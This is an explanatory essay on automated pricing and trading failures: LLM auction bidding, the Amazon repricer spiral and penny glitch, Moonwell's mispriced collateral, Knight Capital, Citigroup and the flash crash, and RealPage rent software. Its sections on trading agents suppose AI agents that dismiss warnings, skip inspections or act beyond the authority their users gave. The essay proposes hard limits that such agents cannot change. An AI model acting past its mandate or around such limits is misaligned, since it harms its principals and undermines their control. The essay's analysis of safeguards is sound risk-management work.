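The researchers measured how far bids were from the theoretical optimum, as a percentage of the average optimal bid. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. The "private value" column is for auctions in which each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to it, so there is no winner's curse.

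| Bidder | First-price, private value | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 25% | 48% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 60% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 60% | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 30% | 15% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly when it knew the item's value, but was off by 30% when it had to allow for what winning would reveal about that value. It still did better than the other models and than the people in earlier experiments, although the human figures are reconstructions from published averages. Most of the common-value results rest on about 30 bids per model. In a separate test of repeated auctions, bidders who could see earlier results showed no meaningful learning.

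All five models are from 2024 and 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger and would probably do much better in this auction, where the instructions state the range of values and the size of the errors. An agent buying a house would get no such instructions, so it would have to notice for itself that an accepted offer suggests the house is worth less than it thought, and then estimate how much less.

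### When both sides have better AI

A better valuation model reduces s, and the overpayment falls with it. When the owner's estimate is as noisy as the firm's, with both standard deviations at $20,000, the firm overpays by $11,300 on average. If only the firm halves its error, the overpayment falls to $3,600. If only the owner does, with the help of an AI system that reads local sales and inspection reports, it rises to $14,300. If both do, it falls to $5,600. So an instant buyer gains from AI that improves both estimates equally, but loses more than before if only the owner's estimate improves.

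An owner's AI agent could also make it easier to shop around by requesting offers from every instant buyer in an afternoon. Going from one bidder to three raises the average overpayment from $16,000 to $20,300 unless the firms lower their offers further. If all three firms used the same valuation model, the extra offers wouldn't benefit the owner, but the firms would overpay for the same houses.

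Even with perfect valuation technology, instant buyers would handle only about 20% of sales in the model of Buchak and colleagues. An empty house costs money every month, and nobody lives there to notice a leaking roof. Cars are easier to price and move, which Buchak and colleagues suggest may be why dealers have long been more common in the car market.

An instant buyer can reduce adverse selection by changing its contract, even if its price estimates don't improve. Opendoor now offers Cash Now, More Later, a product that puts less of the company's money at risk on each house. If part of the owner's payment depends on the resale price, an owner who knows about a hidden fault has less to gain by selling.

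Giving a pricing agent more autonomy would make the problem worse if the agent skipped inspections to save time. A price limit wouldn't stop it from buying a house with a leaking roof, but the firm could set a hard limit on the uncertainty of the agent's estimate and send any house that exceeds it to a human appraiser.

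## Amazon repricing software: a $23.7 million book and one-penny sales

A *repricer* looks up what rivals charge for the same product and applies a rule the seller has chosen, such as "1% below the cheapest competitor". Most of the software that small online sellers use works this way and doesn't estimate what a product is worth, whereas Zillow and Opendoor had to estimate the value of each house. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. The seller picks a starting price, one rule for when it holds the Buy Box (the offer that Amazon puts in front of shoppers) and another for when it doesn't, and what happens if the computed price passes an upper or lower bound. Rules like these are still far more common in online retail than AI pricing.

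The rival often runs a repricer too, which creates a feedback loop.

### Two booksellers

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that both new copies cost more the next day, so he kept watching the prices.

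Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

or a rise of almost 27% a day. Nobody recorded where the spiral began. The table starts from $106.23 and $134.97, the prices to which the two sellers returned afterwards.

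| Cycles | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $106 | $135 |
| 1 | $135 | $171 |
| 2 | $171 | $217 |
| 3 | $217 | $275 |
| 10 | $1,145 | $1,455 |
| 20 | $12,300 | $15,700 |
| 30 | $133,000 | $169,000 |
| 40 | $1.44 million | $1.82 million |
| 50 | $15.5 million | $19.7 million |

Bordeebook's price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. The number of cycles needed to get there is

ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln(1.268) ≈ 51

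so at one cycle a day the spiral would have begun around the end of February. The starting price hardly matters. If bordeebook had begun at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, the climb would have taken only about six days longer. The rules also fit the prices Eisen saw. On his second day of watching, bordeebook's copy reached $3,536,675.57, and eight more cycles from there give a figure within $50 of the peak.

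Neither rule is absurd on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, for example by charging $9.98 against $10.00. Bordeebook's rule looks odder, since it meant a cheaper copy was always listed on the same page. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers and could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted name. If an order came in, it would buy profnath's copy and ship it to the customer, and the 27% markup would cover the trouble. Against a rival who always charged $100, profnath's price would stay at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06, so a seller who tested either rule on a rival's old prices would have found nothing wrong.

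On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed. But Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book back up at $237.19 on April 23. It looks as though somebody corrected the price but left a faulty pair of rules running. One of the sellers may also have changed something, because the old factors don't quite produce $237.19 from the reset prices.

### When two rules settle

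Suppose seller A always charges α times B's price, and B always charges β times A's. Every cycle multiplies both prices by αβ. Prices grow without limit if αβ is greater than 1, fall until they hit a floor if it is less than 1, and stay the same if it is exactly 1. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, αβ ≈ 0.98. A $20 item then takes about 380 cycles to reach a penny, which is about a year at one cycle a day and just over six hours at one a minute.

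No value of αβ leads the two sellers to a sensible price, because neither rule contains any information about what the product costs or what people will pay for it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce*, by the operations researcher Dana Popescu, describes a rule that does. The seller with the better reputation charges a fixed amount, y, based on the lowest price it would accept, plus a percentage of the rival's price. If B charges y + βa, where a is A's price, and A still charges α times B's price, B's price settles at

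y / (1 − αβ)

as long as αβ is below 1. With y = $30, β = 0.7 and profnath's 0.9983, that is about $99.60. A wild starting price does no lasting harm, because each cycle removes about 30% of the distance to $99.60. The fixed amount is no help if αβ is above 1. Bordeebook could have added $30 to its rule, and the book would have reached $23.7 million sooner.

Demand can also anchor a price. A rule that cut the price after each month without a sale would have worked against the spiral, though each cut would have had to be enormous to offset price increases of 27% a day.

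A simpler safeguard is for each seller to refuse to charge more than three times the list price, which would be $318.69 if the list price is taken as $106.23. Bordeebook would reach this ceiling on the fourth cycle, when its rule would set a price of $349. It would charge $318.69 instead, profnath would charge $318.15, and both prices would stay there. A ceiling for either seller would have been enough, because each seller's price was a multiple of the other's. The book would still have been far too expensive, but anyone who looked at the listing could have guessed why.

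The spiral cost the sellers at most the sale of one book, because nobody buys a textbook for millions of dollars. Mistakenly low prices, however, attract buyers.

### The penny sales

On Friday, December 12, 2014, between 7 and 8 p.m., a fault in the repricing software of RepricerExpress, a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, cut the prices of goods on Amazon's British site to as little as 1p. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* reported that the fault hit around 2,000 sellers, and Feedvisor, a competing vendor, put the number of items at up to 75 million. The sellers' pricing errors were correlated only because they used the same vendor, not because they had misjudged the market in the same way.

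The cause of the software failure is unclear. Fortune (2014) described a "self-reinforcing loop", and Popescu also attributes the fall to a rule that undercut competitors. The speed of the fall makes this a little hard to believe. Two repricers that each cut by 1% would need about 460 cycles to bring a £100 mattress down to a penny, or one every eight seconds for an hour. Larger cuts would take fewer cycles, but a bug that sent wrong prices seems more likely. The company's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said only that it had sent "incorrect pricing" to Amazon. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), it was still unclear on Sunday whether the company had found the cause.

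RepricerExpress stopped sending wrong prices within about an hour, but those it had already sent stayed up longer. At 11:08 p.m. it told clients that it was still restoring the original prices, and it largely finished early on Saturday.

Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, learned from a competitor's phone call that all his listings were priced at a penny. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders, he told The Guardian in *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices*. Judith Blackford, who ran a fancy-dress business from Leicestershire, sold 675 items that night. When she called Amazon, the support line was closed until morning.

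### Which orders Amazon could cancel

Amazon cancelled the great majority of the orders. Most of the rest had shipped through Fulfillment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores, packs and ships sellers' stock. Sellers who shipped their own goods could see the price and hold the order. One such seller, commenting on ChannelX (2014), said his packing team checked the price of every order before it left, which a fulfillment company would not do.

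The owner of Go2Games, a video game retailer, said in City A.M.'s *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch* that the fault had affected £358,000 of stock. The company could suspend all the orders in its own warehouse but not about £11,000 of orders that Amazon dispatched, for which customers had paid £146.59. It therefore recovered about 97% of the stock by value, and Amazon's warehouse dispatched the other 3% too quickly to stop. Other sellers did worse. More than £30,000 of Le Corre's orders could not be cancelled, and Stephen Palmer, who sold phones and televisions, said Amazon marked a penny order for 59 phones as dispatched 24 hours after he had asked it to stop.

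The sellers bore the cost, at least at first, because they lost the goods and owed Amazon's fees for handling them. City A.M. reported that one was charged around £4,800 on 12,000 items. Amazon waived its fees on cancelled orders and told sellers to ask the software company about compensation for the rest. Doherty's company had advertised its service as "risk free and safe in every way". EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reported that he had no immediate answer when asked whether sellers would bear the whole loss on shipped orders.

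Sellers reported most of these figures themselves in the first few days, when they were angry and hoping for compensation. The figures are poor evidence of the total loss, though they are good evidence of how it was distributed.

Candelon and colleagues, in Fortune (2026), would automate such price changes because they are reversible. A retailer can change a price back but may not be able to reverse the sales already made at it. On that Friday, mistaken sales could be undone only between order and dispatch, and retailers have good reason to shorten that time.

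### Where to put a floor

A minimum price for each product would have prevented nearly all of this if something other than the faulty repricer had enforced it. Amazon could have done so, because every price passed through its systems. It already had rules for catching likely pricing errors, but sellers could opt out of them. Days before the fault, it had told British sellers that the blanket opt-out would end on January 14, 2015, which turned out to be a month too late. From then on, sellers would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product. If they didn't, Amazon would take down any listing whose price looked like a mistake. There had also been an earlier warning in 2012, when a similar fault at a repricing service reportedly hit about 100 merchants.

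A seller who commented on ChannelX's report objected that setting minimum prices on thousands of listings would take weeks. A formula could save most of that time, for example by setting each minimum at what the seller paid for the item plus Amazon's fees.

A floor can still fail if the software applies it to the wrong number. Repricers often compare total prices, including delivery. Suppose the software targets a total of £6 and Amazon's data feed wrongly reports a £4 delivery charge. The software sets the item price to £2 and calculates a total above the floor, but the customer pays only £2. Informed Repricer (2018) traced unusually high and low prices in September 2017 to strange shipping figures in Amazon's feed. In the Amazon forum thread *Possible Pricing Error*, a seller blamed the same kind of fault for more than 300 sales of £6 items at 67p. A floor on the amount the customer pays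 would have caught the error.

### What a language model would change

A current language model would very probably recognize $1,730,045.91 as a mistake. The same page listed 15 used copies from $35.54, but neither seller's pricing rule factored them in. A pricing agent might also have worked out, as Eisen did within days, that each seller was basing its price on the other's.

But the model has to check each price before it goes out, which costs money. A seller with thousands of products might instead have a model write the pricing rules once and leave ordinary software to run them. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulated market. Models with extended reasoning mostly chose to start with a high price and then match the rival's, while an older model, Llama 3.3, undercut more often. A matching rule multiplies the rival's price by exactly 1, so two such rules don't send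 prices spiraling up or down. Their prices can stay high, however, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found the same tendency in agents that set prices directly.

A costly error in February 2026 involved code that an AI model had helped to write. Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, uses software to value the assets that borrowers put up as security. One of these assets, cbETH, was worth about $2,200. The software took its price in ether, another cryptocurrency, which was about 1.12, but did not multiply it by the dollar price of ether, so it valued cbETH at $1.12. Borrowers who had put up cbETH then appeared to have almost no security, which allowed anyone to pay off a little of their debt and take the cbETH. Bots took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, and left Moonwell with $1.78 million in bad debt. According to Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026), the episode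 lasted about four minutes.

Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traced the error to a code change that a Moonwell contributor submitted and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 co-wrote. This is weak evidence against AI in particular. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reported that the security auditor who first blamed the model later said senior developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million to another mispriced asset in November 2025. Claude could surely have identified $1.12 as wrong if anyone had shown it the figure, but no one did. The software also had no rule to reject a price that had fallen by more than 99%.

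Faster repricing makes this worse. The booksellers' 51 cycles took seven weeks because each seller updated once a day. At one cycle a minute, they would take less than an hour. An agent can also change prices across a whole catalog and on several sites at once. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers against the same problem, and a shop could similarly hold any order priced at less than half of last week's price until a person reviews it.

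Amazon's Seller Assistant, an AI tool, can now adjust prices if the seller approves. A seller would refuse to price a mattress at 1p, but a seller with 3,000 changes to approve in a morning would probably miss a game bought for £10.50 being repriced from £12.99 to £9.99. A price floor set at cost would block both price changes without anyone having to notice them.

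## Knight Capital and the 2010 flash crash: limits and pauses in automated trading

A price floor protects a shop from selling too cheaply. In stock trading, software can also lose heavily by trading far too much at ordinary prices, so firms limit order size and total exposure as well as price. Exchanges add circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, accounted for about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, traced the failure step by step in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

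The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. An order to buy 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100. Unless the router counts the shares it has already bought, it will keep sending orders after the customer's order is filled.

Knight's router still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on.

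In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its old activation flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order. Technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, starting on July 27, but one technician missed the eighth server and nobody checked the work. The flag then started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

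At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems began emailing staff the error message "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, which it would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by more than 10%, so it was partly trading at prices it had distorted.

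Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started running there too. This spread the problem because the old version was the dangerous one, although undoing the latest change is usually a sensible response to a software failure.

### What would have cut Knight's loss

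If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, they passed the $2 million limit Knight had set for the account that held them within a second, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. If Knight had connected a firm-wide limit of $100 million, the router would have stopped after about 41 seconds. The loss would have been about $7 million, assuming it was proportional to the size of the positions.

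The table applies the same assumptions to each control that the SEC found missing.

| Missing control | When it would have acted | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting Power Peg after moving the counting step | 2005 | None, if Knight had then repaired or deleted it |
| A second technician to check the installation | Late July 2012 | None |
| Someone assigned to read the error emails | From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the opening | Probably none |
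| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | The first seconds of trading | Very small |
| A firm-wide exposure limit that blocks new orders | After 41 seconds, if set at $100 million | About $7 million |
| Instructions on when to disconnect the router | Once staff saw the positions | About $10 million for each minute of delay |

Knight had some controls. It capped order prices at 9.5% from the market price, but the cap didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from.

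The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, the *market access rule*, in November 2010. It requires brokers to run *pre-trade checks* that block orders before they reach an exchange if the orders have an implausible price or size, appear to be duplicates, or would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

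Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Citigroup had both hard and soft limits on May 2, 2022, when a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of as the dollar value. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to about $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated and each published a *Final Notice* (2024).

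The trader checked a field that normally displays an order's value. Because the price feed was down, the system had filled in a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them.

A window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings came from hard limits, and the trader dismissed all the others with one click.

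| Stage | Stopped | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| Order as typed | – | $444 billion |
| Hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares per stock | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft limits | $0 | $196 billion |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during selling | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |

The last row doesn't quite add up because the figures are rounded. The selling software was spreading the orders over the day. It had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after selling began. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

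A hard limit on the value of the whole order would have prevented this. Citigroup's New York desk had one, set at $4 billion, but the London desk had only a soft limit of $100 million. The soft limit triggered a warning, but because the price feed was down, it showed only that the system couldn't find the order's value. A final confirmation window showed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". One monitoring team did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders. Another emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

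The hard limits were very loose but still stopped more than half of the order, while more than 600 soft warnings stopped none of it. This is strong evidence against that particular warning window, but weaker evidence against soft limits in general, because regulators don't publish notices about mistakes that a warning caught.

Hard limits have to be high enough for the largest order a desk might legitimately place, so even serious mistakes can pass under them; $4 billion is 69 times what this trader meant to sell. A soft limit can cover smaller mistakes, but its warning would work better as one sentence, such as "this order is 7,600 times larger than your last one", than as 711 lines. Firms also loosen limits and forget about them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup raised the price move that suspended an order from 5% to 15%, and it did not review the change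 until after the accident two years later.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indexes fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

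The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis, and the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its software aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the company had also used human traders and software that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

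A volume target usually makes sense because heavy trading tends to mean that there are plenty of buyers, but volume can also rise without new buyers. High-frequency traders, who use software to trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts and then resold them, often to each other. In 14 seconds just before 2:45:28, they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

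To see how this creates a feedback loop, suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that fast traders resell each contract from the sell program k times. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then in the next minute it sells

0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + k) × S)

With no reselling, the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales per contract, they settle at about 1,960, and with nine, at 9,000. Above about ten, they never settle, because each minute's sales add enough volume to cause even more sales in the next. The price doesn't appear in the formula, just as the book's value didn't appear in the two Amazon booksellers' pricing rules.

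By 2:45:28 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. A circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 over the next three minutes, according to the exchange's Senate testimony (Duffy, 2010).

### Did the sell program cause the crash?

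The exchange disputed the emphasis on the sell program. CME Group (2010) said the seller made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and completed more than half of its program while prices were rising. CME has an interest in defending its market and its customers, but the joint report's figures support the claim about timing. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and 40,000 in the six minutes after it. It sold more than twice as fast during the recovery, so its sales alone can't explain the fall.

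CME's 5% is also misleading because total sales included the contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts, net of their purchases, while long-term buyers took only about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the 80,000, so without it the buyers could have absorbed the rest, if everyone else had behaved the same way.

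Later research mostly supports a combination of causes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined every order in the E-mini, including those that never led to a trade, and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin also thought it highly unlikely that the crash was caused by Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the American government accused of contributing to it with orders he planned to cancel. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, which suggests that their ordinary behavior became harmful when there were few other buyers.

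The finance researcher Bart Zhou Yueshen argues in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the large seller was a victim. Traders normally keep the E-mini's price in line with that of a fund that follows the same index by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Yueshen and Albert Menkveld found that this link broke down before the crash, leaving the seller with only the buyers in the E-mini market. They estimate that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, though their paper, also titled *The Flash Crash*, calls the evidence for the breakdown "suggestive". A seller that ignores the price could easily set off a crash and lose money in it too.

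It is also unclear how much the five-second pause contributed to the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that some trade reports were reaching the market up to 90 seconds late, and that the recovery began just after those reports started carrying a "delayed" label. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary, and the pause may have allowed the data to catch up.

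### When pauses spread disorder

Other pauses worsened the crash that afternoon. Many trading firms had programmed their software to stop when prices moved too far. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with *stub quotes*, token offers far from the market price that dealers post to meet their duty to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 p.m. prices.

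The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers in the E-mini at the same time, whereas a firm that pauses on its own withdraws its offers to buy while others keep selling.

American exchanges responded with a trial rule that paused a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Price bands, known as *limit up-limit down*, later replaced it. For most large companies, the band is 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. A share that has averaged $100 can therefore trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Separate circuit breakers halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, again if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%.

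A circuit breaker can't distinguish a mistake from real news, but a short pause for real news does little harm. *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (Hartle, 2023) recounts that Nasdaq 100 futures jumped on December 13, 2022, after a report of lower-than-expected inflation, and that CME's automatic pause interrupted trading in them.

Many separate pauses can do more harm. On August 24, 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese markets, and the price bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single one. Normally, if such a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, trading firms buy the fund and sell the shares. But many of those shares were paused or hadn't opened yet, so the firms couldn't sell them or be sure what a fund was worth. Many firms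 stayed away, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which set off further pauses. The bands helped the original fall spread to funds whose holdings had fallen much less.

### Limits on trading agents

A capable AI agent might have prevented several of these losses. It could have compared the code on Knight's eight servers and read all 97 emails. It could have read 711 warnings as easily as 18. An agent selling in 2010 would probably have slowed down when the price fell 3% in four minutes.

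But an agent in London would have had the same broken price feed as the trader, and it too could have dismissed the warnings if it had assessed its order as correct. The hard limits should therefore be in separate software that the agent cannot change, at the last point before an order leaves the firm. Knight had checks earlier in the process, but the error arose in the router, after the orders had passed them.

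The limits also need to apply to all of a firm's agents together. Suppose a firm runs 20 agents and lets each hold up to $1 million of shares. If they use the same model and misread the same news, the firm can end up with $20 million in one bad investment. If each agent also has $1 million of unfilled orders, the exposure could reach $40 million before a limit that counts only completed trades takes effect. Knight's position limits did not count unfilled orders. A purchasing agent's spending mandate needs to count them for the same reason.

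A firm also needs to test how it stops an agent. Knight's staff had no instructions on when to disconnect the router, and Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the order. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. A firm could send an absurd order through a copy of all the systems an order passes through, and measure how long it takes to block new orders and cancel the open ones. It also has to decide what happens to a half-finished trade, since stopping an agent partway through a hedge can leave the firm exposed. If many firms' agents stop at the same signal, buyers could disappear from the market as they did in 2010.

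More autonomy makes these controls more important because people have less time to notice a mistake. The CFTC made a similar point in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) and called for a fresh look at safeguards that relied on human judgment and speed. The market access rule already covers an AI agent that trades through an American broker, since it applies to the broker's orders however they originate. But the broker's credit limit may be far above what the agent's principal can afford to lose.

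Official guidance on AI agents is still general. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, the American brokerage regulator FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider human oversight, records of what agents do, and restrictions on their actions, but it did not set any numerical limits.

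## Rent and hotel pricing software: human approval and a shared vendor

Software that prices apartments and hotel rooms usually recommends a price, which an employee can accept or override. This approval step is a soft limit, like the warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed, but employees have to deal with it every day.

The best-documented example is RealPage, a Texas company whose two main pricing products, AI Revenue Management and the older YieldStar, covered about 3 million American apartments. Most details here come from the complaint reproduced in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which accused RealPage and six landlords of breaking antitrust law. The complaint quotes internal documents and testimony, but no trial has tested its account. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, and its side complained of "a great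 deal of misinformation" about how the software works, as quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

### How RealPage produced a daily rent

RealPage's software set a rent for each *floor plan*, a group of similar apartments such as all the one-bedrooms in a building. Every night, it forecast how many apartments in the group would become vacant and how many people would apply. If leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, the software recommended a new rent. Even if leasing was on track, it recommended a change when competing buildings' rents moved, so that the building kept its place in the market. It chose the size of the change by estimating how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, using data that included competing buildings' signed leases.

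The software also calculated a market minimum and maximum from those leases. It could recommend a rent above the maximum but never one below the minimum.

This floor could keep rents up by itself. Suppose four neighboring buildings charge between $1,900 and $2,100, and demand falls so far that $1,750 would be the right rent. The software recommends at least $1,900 to all four. If every manager accepts the recommendation, the next market minimum is again about $1,900. The minimum can fall only if a manager overrides the software or a building that doesn't use it charges less.

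Each building's manager had to review the recommendations by 9:30 a.m. and could accept the new rent, keep the previous day's or enter another. A RealPage employee, known as a pricing advisor, then approved the rents the two agreed on, usually within an hour. Some large landlords had their own staff do this job after RealPage trained and certified them.

A manager could accept every recommendation with one click but had to reject them one at a time, with a written reason for each. RealPage wanted the reason to be something the model couldn't know about, such as construction nearby, rather than a preference for another price. If the advisor disagreed, the dispute went to the manager's boss. One client told RealPage that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept.

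The software then adjusted the floor-plan rent to price each apartment, based on its view, how long it had been empty and when the lease would end. Some of these adjustments also used rivals' data, so a manager who overrode every floor-plan recommendation would still have charged rents that depended partly on that data.

### Automatic acceptance

Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations automatically. The preset limits allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. With a setting called partial acceptance, the software capped larger changes at the limit, so a recommended 5% increase under a 4% limit became a 4% increase.

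These limits controlled how fast a rent could change but not how high it could go. At 8% a week, a $2,000 rent can reach about $2,720 in four weeks without anyone approving it. A landlord who wants a person to look at unusual rents also needs a limit on the total change since the last human review.

According to the complaint, RealPage's training material described building enough trust that landlords would eventually "accept all recommendations". If a landlord didn't want automatic acceptance, advisors were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, a setting that accepted nothing automatically. The advisor then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits, so the landlord never had to make one large decision to hand over pricing.

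### What the acceptance rates show

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. The complaint gives the average acceptance rate for new leases nationwide from January 2017 to June 2023, along with two looser measures of acceptance.

| Final rent compared with the recommendation | Share of floor-plan rents |
|---|---|
| Within 1% | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% |
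| Within 5% | More than 85% |

RealPage's defenders can point out that landlords did not have to follow the software's price suggestions, as Fortune (2025) noted, and that by RealPage's own measure they departed from at least half of them. The Justice Department argues that a manager who moves a price only part of the way toward a suggestion has still been influenced by it.

Neither side's figures measure the software's influence very well. Rents usually change little from one day to the next. If the software recommends raising a rent from $2,000 to $2,040 and the manager refuses, the final rent is still within 2% of the recommendation, so the refusal counts toward the 85%. But the $2,000 may result from recommendations the manager accepted earlier, and then the software had more influence than a count of daily decisions suggests. A better measure would compare each building's rent after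 several months with what the manager would have charged without the software, but the complaint doesn't include this comparison.

National averages also don't show which managers overrode the software's recommendations. An acceptance rate of 45% could mean that every manager considered each recommendation and rejected just over half, or that almost half of managers accepted every recommendation and the rest ignored them all.

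### Hotel managers who left prices alone

*Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022) provides evidence from outside a lawsuit. It uses booking data from midsized European hotels whose managers received price recommendations they were free to ignore. Managers often took a while to change prices after a recommendation. During the delay, the same room stayed on sale at an outdated price, which helps show how guests respond to price.

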